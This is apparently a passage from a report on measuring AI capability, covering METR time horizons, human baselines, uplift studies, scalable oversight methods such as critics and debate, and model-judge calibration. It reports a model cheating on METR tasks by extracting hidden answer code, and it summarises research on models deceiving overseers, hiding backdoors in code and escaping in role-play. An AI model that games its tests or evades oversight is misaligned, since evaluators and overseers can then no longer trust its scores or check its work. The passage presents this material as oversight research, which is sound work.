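| B | 87% | 84% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 66% | 63% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

System A's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. With t in minutes, the fit gives α = 4.787 and β = 0.693, so the 50% horizon is 2^6.91, or about 120 minutes. The table also shows this horizon, along with the 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

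A doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed on another third.

### When a system has no horizon

Suppose System B's success rate falls as tasks get longer but never drops below 60%, while System C fails only 10% of the time. Neither system has a 50% horizon. This measure can therefore be undefined for systems that still make many mistakes, and it can't show that C is better than B on long tasks.

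The usual formula hides this. As long as β is above zero, the fitted curve eventually crosses 50%, whatever the system would really do on longer tasks. Fitted to the rates in the table, it gives B a horizon of roughly 60 hours, which is an artifact of the formula. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon for success rates that fall strictly with length. B's rates do that, but the definition also requires them to fall below one half.

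Success might level off like this if a system could detect and fix most of its mistakes. Its remaining failures might then come from misunderstanding the task at the start, which is not necessarily more common on longer tasks.

Requiring a higher success rate postpones the problem. B's 80% horizon is one hour, while C still has none, so the 80% scale separates them. A 99% horizon would postpone it further, but METR says it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result. If the marking program wrongly rejected correct work on 2% of tasks at every length, even a perfect system would score only 98% and have no 99% horizon.

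METR calculates the human completion time for a task from successful attempts, and uses an expert's estimate when there are too few. Nobody can time a task that no person can finish, and any estimate would be a guess. A system that completed such tasks would get no credit for them on this scale.

### How much a doubling is worth

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of that time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

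They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But their result shows that human time is useful only as far as it predicts how difficult tasks are for AI systems. Stronger models already differ from people in which words they predict well and which parts of an image they use. If their failures also became unrelated to how long people need, β would approach zero and the horizon would become very hard to estimate.

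Suppose three systems each succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks, and there are no tasks longer than that to test them on. Their odds of success are 4 to 1. If the first system's odds halve each time task length doubles, they reach even after two doublings, so its horizon is 32 hours. If β is half as large for the second system, it takes four doublings and the horizon is 128 hours. If β is 0.1 for the third, the horizon is about 119,000 hours, or 60 years of full-time work.

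### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR already lacks measured human times for most of its longest tasks. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of the 31 (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks lacked valid measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to something like 8 or 20.

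New long tasks are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts, the usual number, would cost at least $32,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off to attempt one. METR (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, and since May its chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

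In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
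| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

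*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. METR's researchers did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

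The longer tasks may extend the scale, though Newsroom America describes the human completion times for them as estimates. The open-ended tasks again depend on a human rater, with the limits already described, because someone at METR has to decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful.

### Whose performance sets the unit?

The professionals whose completion times METR uses have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. However, they start each task with no background on the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. If these insiders needed a third of the time on every task, a 12-hour horizon would become four hours, but horizons would still double just as often. If the insiders' advantage grew with the length of the task, horizons would also double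 more slowly.

The unit also depends on the tools people use. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a machine-learning benchmark, uses the time a median AI researcher would need without AI help. It notes that METR let people use language models on some of its tasks. People with such help finish sooner, which shortens the horizon of the system being tested. If METR timed people again every year with the latest tools, the unit would keep shrinking, and the results would leave out part of AI's progress.

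Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's scale greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored by automatic tests. A 12-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to how well a system can do ordinary work that would take an experienced employee a day and a half.

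On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of human baseline could determine whether a system appears to outperform people. If the median player needs 20 actions for a level, the fastest needs 12, and a system needs 15, the system scores 100% against the median player but only (12/15)² = 64% against the fastest. The Foundation also records the fewest actions anyone used on each level. The sum of these is an even harder standard, which perhaps no single player met.

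Combining people's results raises the standard further, which is why the model in Epoch AI's mathematics competition beat the average team but not all eight teams combined. If each team has a 20% chance of solving a problem and they succeed independently, at least one of the eight will solve it 83% of the time. This figure rises with the number of teams, so anyone claiming that a system beats "the best humans" needs to say how many people tried.

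A baseline of average human performance is useful for deciding whether a system can replace an average worker. A baseline set by the best experts is better for detecting progress among strong systems, because systems take longer to overtake it. Once they do, test makers can raise the baseline only by pooling more people or giving them more time.

### What people achieve with a system

Another approach is to measure how much better people do with an AI system than without it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that testing AI against people encourages developers to build replacements for workers, whereas testing people and AI together would reward systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty and help their users learn.

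Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with real software problems and four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how long it took. They would also check whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and test people's unaided skill before and after. Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first check, since trials with people are slow and expensive. They warn that the results depend on how skilled the participants are at working with AI.

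The improvement people get from working with an AI system, compared with working alone, is often called uplift. It rises with the system's ability only to the extent that people use that ability. Suppose a person working alone answers 70% of questions correctly, and the system answers a share s correctly. The person uses the system's answer on a share f of the questions, but can't tell when it is right. The team's accuracy is fs + (1 − f) × 70%, and the uplift is f(s − 70%).

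| System | Accuracy alone | Share of its answers used | Team's accuracy | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 79% | 9 points |
| B | 90% | 40% | 78% | 8 points |
| C | 99% | 40% | 81.6% | 11.6 points |
| C | 99% | 100% | 99% | 29 points |

B is better than A but produces less uplift, because people trust it less. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar effect in work by Bansal and colleagues, who showed that making a system as accurate as possible can reduce a team's performance, since people find it harder to predict when a complex system will fail. C's uplift depends heavily on whether people accept its answers. In the last row they accept all of them, so the team's score is C's own score. The uplift then tracks C's ability exactly, but testing C alone would give the same information without the expense of participants.

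People add most when they can recognise which answer is right. If a person's mistakes are independent of the system's, and the person always chooses correctly between the two answers, then a person working with System A would reach 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 94%, 14 points more than A alone. With System C, the person would reach 99.7%, only 0.7 points more than C alone.

The time people spend checking a system's work also limits measured gains in speed. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking the system's work takes one hour. If the system needs an hour to do the task, the person and the system together take two hours, which is five times as fast as the person alone. If a new system needs only a minute, they take 61 minutes, which is just under ten times as fast. The new system is 60 times faster than the old one, but the measured speedup has only nearly doubled, and it can't exceed ten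 times while checking takes an hour.

These limits matter less when the question is about the team. An employer may want to know what staff will achieve with a new tool. Someone assessing whether a model could help an amateur build a weapon needs to know what the amateur could do with the model's help. If the amateur can't follow the model's instructions, a finding of low uplift correctly answers that question, even though the model may contain all the required knowledge.

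## Helping people judge work they could not produce

AI systems can also help people judge the work of other AI systems by pointing out errors that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI system might claim that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, so someone who tries a few values will probably believe it, and someone counting up from 0 would need 41 attempts to find the error. But if a second system suggests trying 40, they can confirm within a minute that the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

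Several proposed methods rely on this difference. One or more models search an answer for errors, and people only decide whether each alleged error is real. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of how people can supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. If the methods work, a benchmark could still be based on human judgement when nobody involved could have written the answer or marked it unaided.

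### Errors that someone can point to

Marro and colleagues call evidence a "witness" if it proves an answer wrong and a person can check it by looking at only a small part of the answer. Witnesses include a counterexample to a mathematical claim, an input that makes a program give the wrong output, an algebra slip in one line of a derivation, and two passages of an answer that contradict each other.

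For many faults, a critic can't give evidence that others can check. If a critic calls the last chapter of a novel flat, a reader who disagrees has nothing to check. If a critic predicts that a five-year business plan will fail because competitors will cut their prices, nobody can confirm this in advance. A plan can also be bad because of many small weaknesses, none of which is an error by itself. Marro and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, and they leave open whether it would work for ethics, creative writing or policy.

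Even in mathematics, where a valid counterexample proves that an answer is wrong, critics who find none haven't proved that it is right, because they may have missed one.

### Assistants and critics

Researchers can measure whether help improves people's judgement only where they know the right answers and the participants don't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts. Some participants answered exam questions in specialised subjects, from a collection called MMLU. Others answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 alone.

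| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. They asked it for quotations they could find in the story. They also asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation, to see whether the model would contradict itself.

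The results cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help, since the design requires participants who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do with a system that outperforms every expert. The help made people overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where the group's pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the pooled answer was right only 81% of the time.

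A more specialised form of help is a model that only writes criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. However, the measurements suggested that even large models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out.

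OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that a model had written, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than they did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to people's 63% of the time.

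CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did.

McAleese and colleagues then ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had already called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor checked the answer again, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only the answers it had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, it would have exposed problems in 6% of all answers, the same rate as the second contractor.

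To see how a critic would change a benchmark score, suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, model B answers 99% correctly, and people mark every answer as right or wrong.

| How people mark | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, noticing 25% of errors | 97.5% | 99.75% | 2.25 points |
| With a critic, noticing 80% of errors | 92.0% | 99.2% | 7.2 points |
| With a critic, but also rejecting 5% of right answers because of invented errors | 87.5% | 94.25% | 6.75 points |

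The critic restores most of the real nine-point gap. The invented errors narrow that gap only slightly, but because of them even a perfect model would now score only 95%.

Models are still ranked correctly if people notice the same share of each model's errors, but a model whose errors are more convincing can score higher than a better one. Suppose C is right on 95% of questions and D on 92%, and people with a critic notice 80% of C's errors but only 40% of D's. C then scores 96.0% and D scores 96.8%. The experiments on training with human approval showed that developers can produce a model like D without intending to.

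### Letting models argue

A critic's claim can mislead a judge who hears no reply. Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The idea is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

Two studies from 2024 gave different impressions of how well debate works. Khan and colleagues used questions about QuALITY stories that only the debaters could read, and more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that were weaker models than the debaters but had access to the same material. In that setting, debate could do worse than letting the judge answer the question alone, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

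A judge who hasn't read a story can still tell when one debater's account of it contradicts itself, but a judge who doesn't understand quantum mechanics may be unable to follow either side of a debate about it. Judging a superhuman system is closer to the second situation.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) criticises how such experiments measure success. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from one model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. If judges do better with debate, this may only mean that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The judge's accuracy can also be misleading, because a judge who believes everything an honest model says will be very accurate without supervising it.

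Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much a method favours a model that tells the truth. Let p be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and q the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. The version of their score that they use in practice simplifies to

score = 2(p − q).

A judge who believes everything has p = q = 1 and scores 0. The maximum is 2.

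In a small trial on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 1.24 with no help and 1.37 to 1.42 with debate, depending on the format. This means it gave the true answer a probability of roughly 81% without debate and 85% with it, so debate helped only a little on problems that the judge could mostly solve. With consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model, it scored only 0.28 to 0.37. It then gave false answers almost as much probability as true ones, a far worse result than with no help.

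Jiang and colleagues tried replacing the contest with cooperation. Two models that disagree look for the exact point where their answers diverge, and either may change its answer. A weaker model then reads the exchange and decides on an answer. The researchers tested this on 620 difficult questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The table gives averages over several combinations of questions, models and judges.

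| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Judge after cooperation | 62.1% |
| No judge, always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate was no better than chance here, since picking between the two models' answers at random would be right 50% of the time. Cooperation did better, but not as well as always trusting the stronger model. In practice, though, a judge may not know which model is stronger.

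The judge also did very little in the cooperative version. The two models came to agree on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own accuracy. If both had settled on the same wrong answer, the judge would almost certainly have approved it. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are trying to find the truth, and they didn't test human judges. With one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better after cooperation than after debate, but stronger judges did about three points better after debate.

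### When the gap in ability grows

A method that works today may fail if the systems improve and the people judging them don't. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), language models of different abilities played four games in which one side tried to deceive the other. Each model got one Elo rating as an overseer and another as a deceiver. Engels and colleagues compared both ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, a rough measure of general ability because it partly reflects taste.

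They then calculated how often oversight would succeed when the deceiver's general rating was 400 points above the overseer's. The calculations include intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
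| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would presumably succeed about half the time.

How the ratings change with general ability is more informative. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge. The small gain in deception matters for human judges because their own ability stays roughly the same. Suppose a person and a system are evenly matched, and the system then gains 400 points of general ability. If its skill at deception also rises by 400 points, the person's success rate falls from 50% to 9%. If that skill rises by only 100 points, the rate falls to 36%, and if it doesn't rise at all, the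 rate stays at 50%. The best tests for superhuman systems would therefore be ones where extra ability doesn't help a system hide its mistakes.

Nobody knows whether the flat trend for debaters would continue above human level. The results also varied with the questions. On one of the four question sets, more capable models were hardly better even as judges. In the code game, stronger models beat the reviewers more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden. That advantage might level off once nearly all the backdoors work.

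### A benchmark without an answer key

Marro and colleagues turn these ideas into a ranking method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, which they compare to a court. An answer counts as correct if no challenger has shown that it is wrong, even if nobody knows that it is right.

In the first of the method's two stages, a model writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models attack both. They can claim that the question has no definite answer, that the author's answer contains an error, or that the answer omits steps a reader would need to check it. Any successful claim removes the question, so a model gains nothing by asking something impossible or something it can't answer itself.

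In the second stage, the other models answer the questions that remain. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or alleges a specific fault in it. If a model gives no answer, the model that wrote the question wins.

Both stages settle disputes in the same way. One question in the experiment was about an operator that stretches space by different factors in different directions. The model had to prove that these factors, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, shrink towards zero, then state when the sum of their squares is finite, and finally explain why that matters. One answer got the first two parts right, but in the third it called √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) the operator's "trace norm".

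An opposing model objected that this formula gives the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, not the trace norm, which is |λ₁| + |λ₂| + …. If the only nonzero factors are 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7.

Each side could then take up to five turns to discuss the objection, and the model that had given the answer conceded. Of the six models not involved in the dispute, five voted to uphold the objection. GPT-3.5 voted to reject it, although it called the objection valid in its written explanation. The procedure accepts only unanimous votes, so the dispute went to a person. Someone who could not have written the proof could still settle the dispute by looking up "trace norm" in a textbook.

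After all the disputes, each remaining pair of question and answer has a winner. Marro and colleagues feed these results into an extended Bradley–Terry model:

P(the answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^(α + δ − β)).

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's usual ones. If β = 2, α = 0.5 and δ = 0, the answer survives 82% of the time. If the question is unusually hard, with δ = 1.5, this drops to 50%. As in item response theory, the fit estimates all three from the results alone.

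An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the author missed an error, and the wins and losses don't show which. The number α therefore combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at finding mistakes. If an author misses every model's errors, its questions look easy and no longer distinguish between models. It can also rank two models in the wrong order if it misses one's errors more than the other's.

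### What happened with eight models

In the experiment, eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each tried to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. This allowed for up to 352 questions and, with the seven other models answering each one, up to 2,464 answers. Models had up to five attempts to produce a valid question. The four strongest succeeded in every area, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight.

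The first stage left 1,897 of the 2,464 pairs. Authors disputed 618 answers, and the model judges settled most of these disputes unanimously. Human judges had to decide 44 disputes about answers and 17 about questions or their authors' own answers. Including trial runs, they decided 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. All the human judges had a master's degree or a PhD in mathematics or computer science.

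Marro and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the models' scores in three mathematics contests. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. Each time, the ranking of the models as answerers either stayed the same or had one pair of neighbours swapped. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering, reproduced the original order.

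### How much of this would hold above human level

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the eight models were so different. In every contest, four of them scored above 80% and the other four below 28%. A method that could tell only which group a model belonged to, and ordered the models within each group at random, would still have an average correlation of 0.76 with the contest ranking. (The ranks 1 to 8 have a variance of 5.25, and the difference between the groups accounts for 4 of it.) The correlations therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can order the four strong models, which is what benchmark users would want to know.

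The questions were also too easy for those four models. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a stronger model, mark the answers, and it judged 97–99% of the four models' answers to be correct. One sample question asks for the singular points and the genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴, which a graduate student could work out. The experiment therefore didn't test the method in the situation it is meant for, where people can no longer write hard enough questions or check whole answers. A fairer test would use only models of similar strength and have them write questions that the others often get wrong.

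Replacing the human adjudicators was not a demanding test either. They had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes in the final ranking, about 2%, so even poor replacements would probably have changed the order little. The instructions also told the judges to treat a concession as proof that the objection was right. A weak model can often follow that rule without understanding the mathematics, although GPT-3.5 failed to in the dispute about the trace norm. The rule can be unfair to a model that gives in too easily, because the model would lose credit for correct answers it abandoned. Bowman and colleagues' participants found that their assistant sometimes went along with their misunderstandings in this way.

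Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It found contradictions in 160 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The contradiction rate was highest in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, at 14.5–18.3%, and was at most 0.4% among the four strongest models.

This check can't find mistakes that two models share, because their answers agree. Shared blind spots also make a large group of critics less useful than it seems. If seven critics each miss 20% of errors independently, only about one error in 78,000 gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same errors, one in five does. The real models were probably somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text. Also, in the second stage, only one critic, the question's author, checked each answer.

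Marro and colleagues argue that finding errors is much easier than avoiding them. GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques, although GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly. It agreed with 88% to 96% of the other models' critiques. But the paper also reports F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases. These scores fit the agreement rates only if nearly all the agreements were of one kind, most likely GPT-5.4 confirming that an alleged error was real. If so, the critics rarely raised false alarms, but the figures don't show how many errors they missed. Planting known errors in good answers would measure that directly.

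The greatest uncertainty is whether a weak model judging a strong one is a good substitute for a person judging a superhuman system. GPT-3.5 is far worse at mathematics than GPT-5.2, but it was trained on the textbooks that define the terms in dispute. A superhuman system might use concepts that no textbook contains, and a person could need weeks to understand even a single step. People also have different knowledge from weak models and find different arguments persuasive. The human verdicts in the experiment weren't fully independent of AI either, because the adjudicators could use language models to help them understand a problem.

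A sandwiching experiment, in which people without a mathematics degree settle the disputes and specialists then check their verdicts, would come closer to the real situation. It would show how large a gap in knowledge the method can handle, at least up to the level of the specialists.

Above that level, later critics can provide some evidence. Marro and colleagues point out that stronger models can challenge the same questions and answers again, and the new results can go into the same ranking. If a new generation of critics refuted 10% of the answers that had survived the old one, the old scores would have been too high by at least that much. If it refuted almost none, the answers might be correct, or the new critics might be missing the same errors as the old ones.

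## Estimating accuracy with few or no trusted answers

Many benchmarks now use a language model, called a model judge, to mark other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this as a cheaper alternative to human ratings for open-ended questions. A judge can pick the better of two answers or give a single answer a mark.

Anyone who relies on a judge needs to know how often it is wrong. Comparing its verdicts with trusted answers would show this, but such answers are scarce when the models being tested outperform people.

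### Judges that agree with people

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Experts label model responses according to written standards. Engineers then adjust the judge until it agrees with those labels as closely as the experts agree with one another, or until its agreement stops improving.

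Scoring a judge by its agreement with experts makes sense while the experts are the best authority available, but it becomes circular once a model could outperform them. As with a faulty answer key, a judge that repeats the experts' mistakes can score higher than one that is always right, and adjusting a perfect judge to agree more with the experts would make it worse.

Sometimes the labels come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 collections of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between models, and every model in the study came from the same family.

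A judge that agrees with people on one kind of answer may disagree with them on another. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 224 students' solutions from real high-school mathematics exams and 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models playing students. Experts marked both sets. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the experts' by two points or more on 12.8% of the model-written solutions and 28.7% of the students' solutions, and the other three judges also did worse on the students' work. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' solutions, the two human marks were identical 82% of the time and never differed by as much as two points.

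Current models can solve nearly all high-school problems, so being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't make a model good at marking it. However, 26 of Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements were about convention, specifically how severely to penalise an error, and the judge often gave partial credit that the experts had refused. Mao and colleagues also found that the students' reasoning was harder for a language model to predict. Judges might have similar trouble with a future AI system that reasons in unfamiliar ways, even if they had done well on earlier models.

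### How much the choice of judge matters

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how a weak judge affects results on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. They corrected the problem statements and kept 4,181 with an exact final answer that a judge can compare with a reference. Five models attempted these problems, and two judges marked the answers: Omni-Judge, a small, inexpensive model trained to mark this benchmark, and GPT-5 mini, a more capable general model.

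| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini as the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. To see which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. After they excluded cases with a faulty problem or reference answer, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the remaining 84 (96.4%).

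Omni-Judge most often failed because it could not tell whether two expressions were equal. In one hard case, one answer was n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The other was a sum over i from 1 to n, in which each term is the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. The mathematicians used several language models to help prove that the two expressions are always equal.

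The judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so the 96.4% is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. Their total scores for GPT-5 differ by only about one point, or 44 answers, even though they disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. These disagreements nearly cancelled out in GPT-5's total, but Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro six and a half points lower than GPT-5 mini did. Someone who had checked Omni-Judge only against GPT-5's total would have thought it accurate to within about a point.

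For all five models, the difference between the judges was largest on the hardest quarter of the problems, which are the most useful for separating strong models.

Comparing two judges can't reveal mistakes they share. Ballon and colleagues found 61 problems that had originally come with an image, which was usually missing from the dataset. On 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. Of the two judges, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, although no other reply would have been sensible.

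### Correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

If experts can check a small random sample of answers, benchmark makers can use it to correct the judge's estimate of accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 82% of a model's answers on a very large test. Experts check 500 of the answers and find that 455, or 91%, are right. The judge accepted 420 of the same 500, or 84%, so its acceptance rate on this sample was seven points too low. Adding seven points to its overall 82% gives an estimate of 89%.

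This is the simplest version of a method called prediction-powered inference. It is right on average however bad the judge is, because the labelled sample measures the judge's average error directly. It can still be less precise than ignoring the judge, so Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a version that gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = y + λ(J − j).

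Here y is the share of labelled answers that are right (91%), j is the judge's acceptance rate on the labelled answers (84%), and J is its acceptance rate on the rest of the test (82%). The judge accepted a higher share of the labelled answers than of the rest, which suggests that the model did unusually well on them by chance, so the estimate should be somewhat below 91%. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction.

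Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90%, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 81 right ones and one wrong one, which gives the 82% acceptance rate. It rejects nine right answers and nine wrong ones. The best weight is the covariance between verdict and truth divided by the variance of the verdicts, or about 0.49. The estimate is 91% − 0.49 × 2 percentage points, or about 90%.

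With plenty of unlabelled answers and the best weight, each trusted label is worth 1/(1 − r²) labels without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. For yes/no verdicts,

r² = [P(wrong | rejected) − P(wrong | accepted)] × [P(rejected | wrong) − P(rejected | right)].

In the example, half of the rejected answers are wrong, compared with one in 82 of the accepted answers. The judge rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so r² = (0.5 − 0.012) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.39. Each trusted label therefore counts as 1/(1 − 0.39) = 1.64 labels, and the 500 trusted labels give as precise an estimate as 820 would without a judge. With a weight of 1, they would match only about 480, so the simple correction would be slightly less precise than ignoring the judge's verdicts.

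### Why the saving cannot exceed two

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the model it marks can at most double the effective number of trusted labels. Their theorem covers tests where each answer is either right or wrong and the judge either accepts or rejects it. The labelled answers must be a random sample, and the estimate must be right on average without using the content of the questions. The judge's verdicts must be right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Under these conditions r² is at most 0.5, however many verdicts the judge provides.

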